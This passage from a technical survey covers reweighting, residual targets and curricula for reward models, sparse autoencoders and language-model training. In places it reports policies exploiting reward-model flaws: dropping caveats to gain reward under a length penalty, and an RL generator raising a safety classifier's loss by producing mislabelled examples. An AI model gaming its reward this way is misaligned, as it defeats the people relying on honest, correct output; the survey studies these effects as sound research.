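Their results show that focal loss doesn't reliably remove a shortcut. They tested on RM-Bench, where every response comes in three styles, from concise to long and formatted. The correct response has the more elaborate style in Easy pairs, while the wrong one does in Hard pairs. Across three base models, the nine reward models trained with this loss scored 79 to 94% on Easy pairs and 21 to 44% on Hard ones, so all of them still relied heavily on style. Without a version trained on the plain loss, we can't tell whether the focal term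 reduced that reliance. Focal loss can correct a shortcut only through training pairs that contradict it, so, like a large learning rate, it can't help if the shortcut is always right.

### Less weight for misranked pairs

*FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) adapts focal loss to direct preference optimisation (DPO) but reverses its weighting. DPO trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It uses the Bradley-Terry loss, with a score based on how much more likely a response has become since training began. *FocalPO* builds on an earlier finding that DPO rarely corrects the pairs it misranks, even though its gradient emphasises them. It multiplies the loss by $p^\gamma$ instead of $(1-p)^\gamma$, which gives misranked pairs less weight.

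With the paper's exponent of 0.05, the change is mild. The push on a pair at 0.01 falls from 0.99 to 0.61, and on a pair at 0.5 from 0.50 to 0.47. In the worked example, the mislabelled pairs' share of the push would drop from 40% to 29%. FocalPO therefore limits the influence of misranked pairs, but it still pushes a pair at 0.1 harder than one at 0.5.

Liu and colleagues compared the trained models' answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo on a benchmark that corrects for answer length. The win rate for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was 54.7% with FocalPO and 48.2% with DPO, and for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model it was 22.5% and 20.6%. A version that emphasised misranked pairs, as focal loss does, performed worse than DPO. However, it used an exponent of 1, a much stronger intervention than FocalPO's 0.05, so the comparison doesn't show whether the direction or the strength of the weighting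 was responsible. The experiment also measured the quality of the models' answers, not the accuracy of their rankings, so it is indirect evidence about reward models.

The Skywork developers had a similar problem when selecting data. When they added adversarial safety pairs to their training set, the model's general judgment declined by more than its safety judgment improved. They then kept only the adversarial pairs that an earlier version of the model had already ranked correctly, and safety scores improved with a negligible effect on other scores. Wrong labels would explain both this result and FocalPO's, but so would pairs that are too hard for the model to learn.

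### Reweighting criteria instead of examples

*Focal Reward* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to reinforcement learning with rubrics. A language model scores each response on several criteria, such as fluency or compliance with an instruction, and the reward is a weighted sum of those scores. With fixed weights, a fluent response can earn a high reward even if it doesn't do what the user asked.

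Focal Reward estimates how well the policy's current responses satisfy each criterion, from 0 to 1, and counts the best responses most. It multiplies each criterion's weight by roughly $(1 - P_k)^2$, where $P_k$ is the estimate for criterion $k$, then rescales the weights to keep their sum constant. Suppose fluency and a required first-person voice start with equal weights, and their estimates are 0.9 and 0.4. The factors are 0.01 and 0.36, so the first-person voice gets 97% of their combined weight.

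The Focal Reward experiments keep the judge, the rubrics and the training algorithm the same, so they isolate the effect of reweighting, unlike AdaJudge's. Averaged over six benchmarks, Focal Reward beat the strongest fixed weights by 1.38 to 2.50 points for three language models. In the general-domain experiment with the smallest model, the average score on initially hard criteria rose from 5.24 to 5.71 out of 10, while the score on easy criteria barely changed (9.51 and 9.50).

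Focal Reward's gain over uniform weights depended on updating the weights during training. With the smallest model, it averaged 48.62 on four benchmarks. When Huang and colleagues computed the focal weights once and then froze them, the average was 46.04, about the same as with uniform weights. A criterion that is hard at the start may become easy later, and a frozen weight doesn't adjust for that change.

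These results concern the reward for a policy, so they don't show that focal loss helps to train a reward model. But the risk from noise is similar, because a criterion that the judge wrongly scores low would get more and more weight, just as a mislabelled pair does.

### Weighting pairs by their measured effect

A pair's difficulty doesn't show whether learning from it would help. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, measure the effect of each pair instead. They first train a reward model in the usual way, then sample many slightly altered versions of its parameters that still fit the training data. If the versions with a lower loss on a particular training pair also tend to have a lower loss on RM-Bench's Hard pairs, giving that training pair more weight should help with Hard pairs. The estimate is a covariance across the samples, called a susceptibility:

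$$\chi_j = -\text{Cov}(\phi,\; \ell_j - L),$$

where $\ell_j$ is the loss on training pair $j$, $L$ is the average training loss and $\phi$ is the benchmark loss. The researchers then solve for weights that should raise the loss on Easy pairs and lower it on Hard ones, and retrain the model. Raising the Easy loss is deliberate, because a model that relies on style does too well there. About 5% of the training pairs received negative weights, and for these the method swapped the preferred and rejected responses.

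With a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, accuracy rose by 14.2 ± 1.2 points on Hard pairs and fell by 14.0 ± 1.4 points on Easy pairs over five runs. The table comes from separate single runs, some of which used weights based only on the difference in length. RewardBench 2 is a separate benchmark that the researchers also consulted when choosing their settings.

| Training weights | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
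|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 87.6 | 70.0 | 42.0 | 74.0 |
| Susceptibility-based | 74.0 | 68.7 | 54.3 | 72.5 |
| Length only | 46.3 | 66.7 | 72.0 | 64.6 |

The length-only weights overcorrected so much that the model did better on Hard pairs than on Easy ones. Wang and colleagues didn't tune these weights, and milder ones might have worked better, so the comparison rules out only a crude length correction.

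The Normal column matters most for subtle distinctions, because both responses in a Normal pair have the same style and the model has to judge the content. Accuracy on these pairs didn't improve. On programming questions it was close to chance before and after (52.2% and 52.9% over five runs), and accuracy on Hard programming pairs stayed at about 29%. The new weights made the model rely less on style, but didn't teach it to recognise correct code. For comparison, Wang and colleagues cite a Llama-based reward model, trained on 26 million curated pairs, that reaches 95.0% on Normal pairs and 86.5% on Hard ones.

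The reweighting also hurt accuracy in one area, RM-Bench questions that sound alarming but are harmless. The correct response to these questions is a full answer, and the wrong one may be a short refusal. Accuracy on the Easy pairs of this type fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. The researchers traced much of the drop to 2,112 training pairs in which a long answer beat a short refusal. The method had given these pairs an average weight of only 0.27. Setting their weights back to 1 raised the accuracy to 83.0% without reducing the gain on Hard pairs.

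Computing the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on high-end GPUs. The weights can be reused within a model family, and they raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and 13.6 points in a 27-billion-parameter one, but by only 2.8 points in a Llama model. A more basic limitation is that the method needs a benchmark for the distinction the designer cares about, and here the same benchmark was used to set the weights and to measure the result.

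### Why long training can cancel the weights

All of these methods assume that a larger weight changes what the model learns. On separable data, where some setting of the parameters gets every training example right, the change may be temporary. Scaling up the scores of such a model drives the loss on every example toward zero, so the lowest possible total is zero for any set of positive weights. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) shows that training only the score layer of a reward model is logistic regression on the differences between response vectors, so this applies to reward models too.

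Take two pairs that share no features, each at distance 1, and give one of them a weight of 10. Under gradient flow from a margin of zero, a pair with weight $k$ satisfies

$$m + e^m = 1 + kt.$$

At $t = 1$ the margins are 0.44 and 2.18, so the heavier pair's margin is almost five times as large. At $t = 1{,}000$ they are 6.9 and 9.2. The model's predictions for both pairs are now nearly certain, and the tenfold weight has added only about $\ln 10 = 2.3$ to the margin. The lighter pair reaches every margin the heavier one does, but takes ten times as long. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) also analyses how weights affect the speed of convergence in linear models.

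Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found this pattern in neural networks across several architectures, tasks and datasets. Weights had a large effect early in training, but the effect then faded. With most weight ratios between 256:1 and 1:256, the final result was indistinguishable from unweighted training. A small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), which included a test with unbalanced image classes, found broadly similar results.

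Early stopping preserves the effect by ending training before the lighter examples catch up. L2 regularisation, which penalises large network weights, also restores some of the effect by stopping the margins from growing indefinitely. In the two-pair example, a penalty of $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda m^2$ on each margin with $\lambda = 0.01$ leaves final margins of 3.4 and 5.2. With $\lambda = 1$ they are 0.40 and 1.63, a ratio of about four. The influence of the example weights therefore depends on the strength of a seemingly unrelated penalty, and Byrd and Lipton ask how to choose the two together. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, had no such effect in their experiments. Batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values, restored some of the effect, according to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024).

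This limit is less of a problem for reward models than for image classifiers trained over many epochs. Developers often train reward models on each pair only once or twice, so weights can still affect the result, and noisy preferences may not be separable. Weights can also help in longer runs, since learning a subtle distinction ten times faster may let the model learn it before training stops.

### Calibration

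A model is calibrated if the things it predicts with 80% probability happen 80% of the time. Cross-entropy encourages this, because its average is lowest when the prediction equals the true frequency. Reweighting generally moves that minimum away from the true frequency.

Multiplying the loss on one class by $k$ distorts the model's predictions by multiplying the predicted odds of that class by $k$. If a spam filter is trained with each spam email weighted 175 times as heavily as an ordinary one, the prediction that minimizes its loss for an email with a 2% chance of being spam is 78%. Subtracting $\ln 175 \approx 5.2$ from the predicted log-odds corrects this. Without the correction, anyone who reads the output as a probability will overestimate the chance of spam, and a 50% threshold will produce far too many false alarms.

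Focal loss pulls predictions toward 50%. If 80% of people prefer one response to another, focal loss with an exponent of 2 is lowest on average when the model predicts about 63%. If 95% agree, it is lowest at about 75%. The order of the predictions doesn't change, so a flexible enough model would still rank responses correctly, and a developer could in principle convert its outputs back to true frequencies.

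The same tendency can help when a model is overconfident. In the one-pair calculation with a weight of 1, the predicted probability reaches 99.9% by $t = 1{,}000$ under cross-entropy, but only about 95% under focal loss with an exponent of 2. Which loss produces the better-calibrated model in practice therefore depends on how long training lasts and how noisy the labels are.

For reward models, the compression also shrinks the differences between scores. A preference shared by 80% of people corresponds to a margin of 1.39 under the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss and about 0.52 under the focal one. This doesn't affect best-of-N selection, but it flattens the objective for reinforcement learning unless the training algorithm rescales the rewards.

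## Residual targets: removing what is already predictable

Unlike reweighting, which changes how much each example counts, a residual target changes what the model has to predict. The designer fits or identifies the easy component, removes it from the target or the input, trains a model on the remainder, and adds the easy component back if the final prediction needs it. In the running example, one model learns $3a$, a second learns $0.3b$ from the differences $y - 3a$, and their sum predicts $y$. Direct advantage estimation similarly separates a question's difficulty from the effects of single steps.

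Gradient boosting, a standard method for tabular data, repeats the procedure many times. It builds a prediction as a sum of small models, usually shallow decision trees, and fits each new one to the negative gradient of the loss at the current prediction. For half the squared error, that negative gradient is the residual $y - \hat y$.

### Why subtraction alone adds no signal

One might expect the second model to get a stronger signal because $3a$ no longer drowns out $0.3b$. But the gradient of squared error is already proportional to the residual. Let $g$ be the first model, now frozen, and $h$ the second, with parameters $\theta$. Training $h$ on the residual minimises

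$$\big((y - g) - h\big)^2 = \big(y - (g + h)\big)^2,$$

which is also the loss for training the sum $g + h$ on the original target. The gradient is $-2(y - g - h)\,\partial h/\partial\theta$ in both cases. In the running example, the slope in $w_b$ starts at $-0.6$ whether the target is $y$ or $0.3b$.

Any benefit must therefore come from something else that changes along with the target. The second model may add capacity that the easy component would otherwise use up. Boosting depends on this added capacity, since no single shallow tree could fit the whole target. Later training also can't overwrite what the first model learned, because the two models have separate parameters.

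Rescaling the remainder can also help. In the two-layer path model, an effect of 0.3 takes 9.5 units of time to reach half its correct size. Dividing the remainder by 0.3 increases the effect to 1 and reduces that time to 3.5 units. But rescaling also enlarges any noise. If $y$ contains noise of variance 1, the remainder has variance 1.09 before rescaling, and $b$ accounts for only 8% of it.

Removing the easy feature from the input allows a higher learning rate. In the linear model, the common feature $a$ capped the learning rate at 2. If $a$ is not an input and the gradients are exact, a learning rate of 100 fits the rare feature $c$ in one step.

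Subtracting the easy feature's predictions from the target fails completely when the easy feature and the subtle one predict the same labels. A model that predicts from the red arrows in the chess book leaves a residual of zero, so a second model has nothing to learn. The designer has to erase the arrows from the boards instead.

### Second autoencoders trained on the first one's errors

In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) applied the procedure to SAEs that miss features of specialised text. They froze an existing SAE and trained a second one, with 1,024 latents and about five active at a time, to predict the first one's reconstruction error on a chosen domain. For the language model Qwen-2.5-7B, adding the two outputs raised the variance explained from 0.571 to 0.716 on chemistry text, from 0.455 to 0.725 on Russian text and from 0.693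 to 0.774 on United Nations debates. Results on general text hardly changed.

In one comparison, they added 1,024 new latents directly to the old SAE and trained only those, without a residual target. This explained 0.774 of the variance on the debates, the same as the residual method, which fits the algebra above. However, it used 64 active latents per token instead of 61 and did slightly worse on general text. Koriagin and colleagues suspect that the new latents competed with the old ones. Fine-tuning the whole SAE explained more of the variance on the debates, 0.850, but its score on general text fell from 0.719 to 0.515. The residual method's main advantage was that it preserved what the SAE had already learned.

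Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, repeat the step over several rounds. Each new SAE takes the remaining error as both its input and its target, whereas the second SAE in the previous method takes the original activation as input. They compared their ensembles with one larger SAE with the same number of latents and similar sparsity, so size alone can't explain the gains in reconstruction and concept detection. But their ensembles that averaged SAEs with different random starts also brought gains, so not all of the benefit of combining SAEs comes from residuals.

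The easy component can also be the part that is predictable from context. *Priors in Time* (2025) splits each activation into a part that correlates with earlier tokens and a novel remainder, which the method assumes is independent from token to token.

### Massive activations

The activations of some language models contain an easy component so large that it distorts both the training and the evaluation of SAEs. At certain tokens, a few dimensions take enormous values. Early layers produce these massive activations, which help later layers direct attention to those tokens. Massive activations can put up to 99.9% of the variance along one direction, the first principal component.

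In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan trained TopK SAEs with 64 active latents on the middle layers of ten models. If $w$ is the first component's share of the variance, the unexplained fraction of the total is

$$U_{\text{total}} = w\,U_{\text{first}} + (1-w)\,U_{\text{rest}}.$$

In Qwen-2.5-7B, the first component accounts for a share $w = 0.99888$ of the variance. The SAE reconstructed that component almost perfectly but left 33% of the remaining variance unexplained. That 33% is only $0.00112 \times 0.33 = 0.00037$ of the total variance, so the reported variance explained was 99.96%.

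The large component also made the SAEs' most important latents unreliable. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much the language model's loss rose when they set each one to zero. In the five most affected models, 43 to 48 of the top 50 had no close match in an SAE trained from a different random start. Of 50 latents picked at random, only 19 to 27 would lack a match.

This happens because a TopK SAE can rebuild one direction in infinitely many ways. Suppose two latents each point 80 degrees away from it, on opposite sides. If both have activation 2.9, their sum is one unit along the direction, since their sideways parts cancel. Different training runs can produce different pairs. Deleting one latent leaves a sideways error of 2.8 units, which damages the language model and makes that latent look important. Removing only the sideways parts of the top latents in four of the models reproduced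 88 to 100% of the damage.

Their remedy, called bypass, computes the first principal direction $v$ from the centred activations and trains the SAE on

$$x - (v^\top x)\,v.$$

Bypass restores the removed part before the reconstruction goes back into the language model. The table gives results for five of the models. "Matched latents" is the share of the top 50 latents that have a close match in another run, and "damage" is the rise in the language model's loss when the SAE's output replaces the original activations.

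| Model | Variance in first component | Rest unexplained, standard → bypass | Top latents matched, standard → bypass | Reduction in damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 33.0% → 21.8% | 6% → 99.5% | 44% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 14.1% → 13.7% | 5.5% → 73% | 8% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 22.7% → 22.3% | 6% → 92% | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 25.5% → 24.3% | 39.5% → 94.5% | 3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 21.7% → 21.5% | 92% → 94.5% | 3% |

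Freed capacity probably explains most of the improvement in reconstruction. At tokens with massive activations, about 63 of the 64 active latents in the standard SAEs for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen were partly aligned with the first direction. At ordinary tokens, 27 were partly aligned in Qwen and one to three in the other two models, which fits Qwen's much larger gain. Bypass also uses one extra number per token, but reducing the SAE to 63 active latents to compensate kept 99% of Qwen's gain and 68 to 80% of the gain in three other models.

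For Qwen, whitening, which rescales the directions to have similar variance, reduced the error outside the first component by 39%, about as much as bypass did in the same comparison (38%). Whitening also raised the total error to 2.4 times the standard value.

The problem is severe in GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and all but the smallest of the four Pythia models. It is milder in Llama-3.1, where the massive values occur mainly at the first token. Excluding that token cuts the first component's share from 97% to 3% in the 8-billion-parameter Llama but leaves it at 99.7% in Qwen. Gemma-2 shows little sign of the problem. Several public SAE collections largely avoid it because their developers normalised the activations or filtered out extreme ones.

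Other methods besides removing the component can also give reproducible top latents. Penalizing large activations in GPT-2's TopK loss raised the matched share from 6% to 95% with almost no change in reconstruction, because two slanted latents need larger activations than one aligned latent. Keeping the standard SAE but leaving the aligned latents out of the ranking gave a matched share of 77.5% to 96%.

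Bypass did little to improve the dictionary as a whole. The share of all latents with a match in another run stayed between 44% and 68%, and accuracy on four text-classification tasks changed by less than a point on average. The experiments support removing the first component in affected models as a correction that takes little compute, but they don't show that an SAE then finds the rare features that matter for oversight.

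### Projecting out what an earlier network used

Principal components help only when the easy feature has high variance. Morwani, Batra and colleagues, in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023), instead remove whatever the first network relied on. Their method, OrthoP, trains a network and finds the few input directions to which its first layer mainly responds. If $P$ projects an input onto those directions, the second network trains on

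$$x - Px.$$

The method keeps the labels unchanged, so it can work even when the first network already predicts all of them, a case in which a residual target fails.

The inputs were 2,048 features from a pretrained image model. On data that joins a handwritten digit to a photograph, the first network relied on a single direction and was 99.7% accurate. The second network was still 99.0% accurate with that direction removed. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, removing 150 directions lowered accuracy only from 72.0% to 69.6%. The inputs therefore contained a lot of useful information that the first network had largely ignored.

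The two OrthoP networks' errors also overlapped less than those of two independently trained networks. On a set of bird photographs, Morwani and colleagues scored the difference between two networks' errors from 0, when one network's errors include all of the other's, to 100, when they share none. The independently trained networks scored 2.9, and the OrthoP pair scored 14.5. When the researchers added random noise to the inputs, combining the OrthoP pair's predictions was also more accurate than combining those of independent networks.

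OrthoP needs no label for the easy feature, but the designer can't control what the second network learns instead, which may be a subtle distinction or another shortcut. Linear projection can also remove useful information that shares a direction with the shortcut, which may be why accuracy fell from 79.7% to 71.9% on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

### Models that learn the length bias

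Residual methods for reward models have mostly targeted length. The crudest version subtracts a constant times the response's length from its score. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) estimates the length-related part of the reward by local regression, which makes a series of weighted linear fits to responses of similar length. The estimated relationship between length and reward therefore doesn't have to be a straight line.

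Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, used a second model during training. Their method, a product of experts, combines a main reward model $r_\phi$ with a small "bias-only" model $r_\psi$:

$$\hat r = \text{Softmax}(\log r_\phi + \log r_\psi).$$

The main expert and the bias expert learn from the same preferences. The bias expert has fewer parameters and a higher learning rate, and random noise in its input obscures the meaning of the text, so it should pick up crude cues such as length. After training, the developers keep only the main expert.

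A simplified version shows why this might work. If the two experts' margins are summed, the gradient on the main expert's margin has size $1 - p$, where $p is the probability they jointly assign to the preferred response. Suppose the bias expert favours the longer response by a margin of 2 and the main expert is undecided. The gradient has size 0.12 if people preferred the longer response and 0.88 if they preferred the shorter one. The main expert therefore learns mostly from pairs that contradict the length rule. As with focal loss, those may include mislabelled pairs.

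With human judges, responses from a language model trained with the main expert won 57.5% of comparisons against responses from ordinary training, counting ties as half. In one setting, the average response length fell from 689 to 586. But the bias expert seems to have learned more than length. In a test of several model sizes, the largest bias expert predicted 66.7% of preferences and the largest main expert 67.5%, while always choosing the longer response is right only about 58% of the time in a closely related dataset. The method may therefore also have discouraged the main expert from learning some useful cues.

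Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, avoid this by giving the second model nothing but the length. They first train an ordinary reward model $r$, then a small network whose output $\hat r$ depends only on length. The small network minimises

$$L_{\text{fit}} = -\,|\rho(r, \hat r)|,$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation across a batch. In the last stage, the two models take turns training, eight steps at a time, and the reward model minimises

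$$L = L_{\text{BT}} + |\rho(r, \hat r)|,$$

where $L_{\text{BT}}$ is the Bradley-Terry loss. The reward model must predict preferences while making its scores as hard as possible to predict from length. The fitted curve rose steeply up to about 100 tokens and then flattened, so a constant penalty per token would have been a poor match.

The table gives accuracy in percent on held-out preferences.

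| Reward model | All pairs | Longer response preferred | Shorter response preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 70.1 | 80.7 | 56.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, bias fitting | 69.8 | 73.6 | 65.7 |
| Gemma2-9B, ordinary | 66.4 | 80.9 | 47.6 |
| Gemma2-9B, bias fitting | 67.3 | 69.1 | 66.4 |

These figures are weak evidence that the reward models learned anything new about content, because shifting every score in favour of shorter responses would also raise the last column and lower the one before it. Stronger evidence comes from a test in which each reward model picked the best of eight responses. GPT-4 preferred the picks to a reference answer more often after bias fitting, even with a correction for length. The rate rose from 68.3% to 72.6% with Qwen and from 62.9% to 66.7% with Gemma.

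### When length is part of quality

A longer answer may be better because it explains more, and some users ask for detail. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the right correlation between reward and length may not be zero.

Suppose quality $q$ and length $l$ both have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5, and a perfect reward model outputs $q$. Removing everything that length predicts leaves $q - 0.5\,l$. This discards a quarter of the variance and gives the shorter of two equally good responses a higher score. A better approach would remove only the amount by which the model rewards length more than people do. Measuring that amount requires comparing responses that differ in length but not in quality, much as paired counterfactuals change a request's intent but keep its vocabulary.

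Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, found signs of overcorrection when they retested the local-regression method on five reward models. With all prompts pooled in a set of general instructions, the method cut the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037. But among responses to the same prompt, the four newer models now scored shorter ones higher, and in three of them this bias was stronger than the original. On school mathematics problems, all five models scored longer responses higher after the correction, and the accuracy of the answers selected by one model fell by 3.6 points.

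Pooling data across prompts is a likely reason. Some questions need longer answers than others, so a curve fitted across prompts can differ from the relationship within a prompt, which is the only one that matters for choosing between answers to the same question. However, a method by Fein and colleagues that removes a linear length signal did improve results for four of the five reward models.

### Bias substitution

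Suppressing one shortcut can also make a policy rely more on another. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution and demonstrated it with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They trained it by reinforcement learning with the reward

$$r - \lambda\,\frac{\text{tokens}}{100},$$

using four random seeds for each of three values of $\lambda$. Going from no penalty to $\lambda = 8$ shortened the average response from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. The model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, although its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Confidence also became a worse guide to whether an answer was correct, with its AUROC falling from 0.72 to 0.65. Without the penalty, the same training left these measures at their original levels.

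The proposed mechanism is that hedging takes words and reward models tend to favour confident answers, so under a length penalty, dropping caveats raises the reward in two ways. The experiment clearly shows that the penalty caused the change, but not that overconfidence caused all of the lost accuracy. Shorter answers may also leave less room to work out a fact. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, which is evidence against a general loss of knowledge.

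A length penalty could also encourage flattery. Among 14,375 responses to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, those that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after accounting for the prompt and the model. However, the length penalty in the Llama experiment had no significant effect on flattery.

An ordinary benchmark can miss such substitutions because it scores a fixed set of responses, while training moves the policy toward responses that the set may not contain. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed only on the fixed set can always distinguish a successful correction from a substitution or an overcorrection, even if the true reward of every response is known. In their construction, the same reward model and correction lead to different outcomes depending on the starting policy.

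They also reviewed 30 published methods for reducing biases in preference learning and found that none reported enough evidence to rule out substitution. Five showed the true reward falling in at least one setting. Twelve others measured an improvement in the policy's responses but didn't track whether other biases grew. The missing measurements don't show that these methods failed, and the bias-fitting results above may well be real improvements.

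The proposed test uses the corrected reward model for best-of-N selection or a short training run, starting from at least two different policies, and measures correctness, length, confidence and flattery in the resulting responses. A policy that passes could still have shifted to a bias that nobody measured.

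## Curricula: choosing and ordering examples by difficulty

A curriculum changes which examples the model sees and when, without changing the loss or the target. Developers use three main designs. An easy-first curriculum starts with simple examples and works up to difficult ones. A hard-phase curriculum trains on all the examples, then adds a final round on those the model still gets wrong. Continuous selection tests the model throughout training and picks questions that the model can solve only some of the time.

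Only the easy-first design changes nothing but the order. The other two also change how often the model sees each example, and a final round adds training. The linear model with the rare feature $c$ shows why this matters. If the variance of an input changes during training, the error that remains on its weight is

$$w_i^*\,\exp\Big(-\int_0^t \sigma_i^2(s)\,ds\Big),$$

which depends on the total exposure and not on its timing. When the 1% of examples that contain $c$ are scattered over 500 units of time, the error on $c$ falls to $e^{-5}$, or 0.7%. Gathering them into a single block of 5 units, in which $c$ has variance 1, also gives $e^{-5}$. Showing the block twice gives $e^{-10}$. In this model repetition helps and order does nothing.

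The order of examples matters when later training can undo earlier training, or when the learning rate changes. If the learning rate falls linearly to zero, the first 1% of the run supplies about 2% of the total step size, and the last 1% supplies 0.01%. An easy-first curriculum can therefore leave the hard examples until the model has almost stopped learning.

### Scoring difficulty

The simplest difficulty score is the model's loss on an example or, for text, its perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token. But a wrong label also produces a high loss, even on an easy example. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in a generator trained by reinforcement learning to produce difficult examples for a safety classifier, with the classifier's loss as the reward.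 The generator soon produced unsafe responses to safe prompts and safe responses to unsafe ones, which raised the loss without making the examples more instructive.

Another score samples several answers from the model and counts how many are correct. Suppose an easy example has a flipped label and the model gives the true answer 95% of the time. There is an 81% chance that none of four sampled answers will match the recorded label, which makes the example look far too hard. Choosing examples with two or three matches out of four avoids nearly all such mislabeled examples, since they get that many matches only 1.4% of the time. But it may well select examples on which human annotators would disagree. Four samples are also too few to measure difficulty precisely. An example that the model gets right 90% of the time has a 34% chance of getting at least one wrong answer and being counted as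 difficult.

A third option is to score examples with a separate reference model, such as a smaller model or an earlier version of the one being trained. This takes little compute, but a reference model's mistakes have the same two possible causes, and examples that are hard for a small model may be easy for a large one.

### Easy first, hard first or shuffled

Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Good Curriculum?*, tested the effect of order alone by fine-tuning three language models on the same 20,000 mathematics problems with the same training budget. They varied only the order and the difficulty score used to sort the problems. The table gives accuracy in percent when they sorted by number of reasoning steps. GSM8K contains school word problems, and MATH contains much harder competition problems.

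| Model | Test | Shuffled | Easy first | Hard first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | GSM8K | 53.5 | 54.3 | 56.1 |
| Mistral-7B | GSM8K | 60.4 | 59.8 | 65.6 |
| Llama3.1-8B | GSM8K | 62.5 | 60.4 | 70.9 |
| Gemma3-4B | MATH | 21.7 | 25.8 | 19.5 |
| Mistral-7B | MATH | 18.8 | 16.4 | 17.6 |
| Llama3.1-8B | MATH | 18.6 | 21.9 | 20.3 |

Hard-first training did best on the easier test for all three models, and easy-first training did best on the harder test for two of them. One plausible reason is that a model does best on whatever it was trained on last. But when difficulty was scored in other ways, different orderings did best, and Jia and colleagues conclude that no ordering is best for every model and task. Each test had 512 problems, so an accuracy near 60% has a standard error of about 2 points, and many of the smaller differences could be chance.

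*Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) reports a similar result for reinforcement learning on logic problems. Training favoured whichever problems came last, hard or easy, and neither order did as well overall as a uniform mixture. Mixing in 20% of earlier examples helped most on the earlier or easier problems, which suggests that the models had been forgetting them.

*Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) compared easy-first training with random sampling on synthetic deduction problems, using several model families and both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. With a fixed training budget, easy-first order had no consistent advantage. The comparison directly tested the idea that a model needs to learn the simple parts before it can learn to combine them, and the results gave it little support.

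Ordering examples may still make training more reliable. *Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis* (2026) fine-tuned a language model to design neural networks, ordering the reference designs by similarity. A random order matched or beat the curriculum's best score at three of five steps and did clearly worse at one. But the random order's scores varied much more between passes through the data, and in one case they collapsed completely. The curriculum would therefore add little for a developer who can test every checkpoint and keep the best, but it might help more if they have to use the last one.

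### Ordering the data in pretraining

Order could matter more in pretraining, because a language model usually sees each text only once. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) trained models with 14 million to 410 million parameters on 300 billion tokens. They trained each size on the same texts in four orders: random, sorted by the age at which people learn the words, sorted by how common the words are, and sorted by the variety of verbs. They also trained a model with 1 billion parameters, but only in the random and verb orders.

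All three scores correlated with the models' loss on a text, at 0.62 to 0.76 on average, so sorting from low to high roughly put the texts that were easy for the models first. This order differed from one a teacher would choose. Computer code came early because it has few recognisable verbs and many of its terms are missing from the word lists, so they score zero. The last texts included junk such as keyword-stuffed insurance advertising and a list of Spanish verbs with translations.

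Elgaar and Amiri compared how training progressed under different example orders by fitting a hidden Markov model, which divides a sequence into recurring states, to 14 measurements of the smallest models' weights. Training went through the same sequence of phases under every order, but the time spent in each phase differed. In models of up to 70 million parameters, random order also produced gradients that were noisier relative to their magnitude.

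In models of up to 160 million parameters trained in random order, a few directions suddenly came to dominate the output layer late in training, and the loss began to rise again. This is probably related to a small model's output layer having too few dimensions to represent all the word distributions that language requires. The sorted orders avoided the sudden change. At 410 million parameters the difference had almost vanished, and the run with 1 billion showed no sign of a lasting advantage from sorting.

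The final results were mixed. One of the tests, BLiMP, checks whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one, so it is a good test of subtle distinctions. The table shows percent accuracy on two parts of BLiMP, one about questions with words such as "what" and the other about phrases such as "at least".

| Test and order | 14M | 31M | 70M | 160M | 410M |
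|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, verb order | 54.6 | 74.2 | 77.5 | 76.2 | 82.2 |
| Questions, random order | 42.4 | 55.5 | 63.9 | 75.0 | 83.7 |
| Quantity phrases, verb order | 31.4 | 47.4 | 71.5 | 77.6 | 86.6 |
| Quantity phrases, random order | 61.9 | 63.1 | 75.5 | 95.3 | 85.6 |

Averaged over the five sizes, the verb order scored about 9 points higher than random order on the questions and about 13 points lower on the quantity phrases. The other two sorted orders also did worse than random order on the quantity phrases. Elgaar and Amiri selected the parts of BLiMP where the orders differed, so most other parts would show smaller effects.

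Reversing the verb order removed the 31-million-parameter model's late advantage in average accuracy on eight general benchmarks. But sorting the texts also changed when the model saw code, scientific abstracts and web pages, so difficulty may not be the cause. Sorting within each source would separate the two explanations.

### Why reinforcement learning needs easy questions

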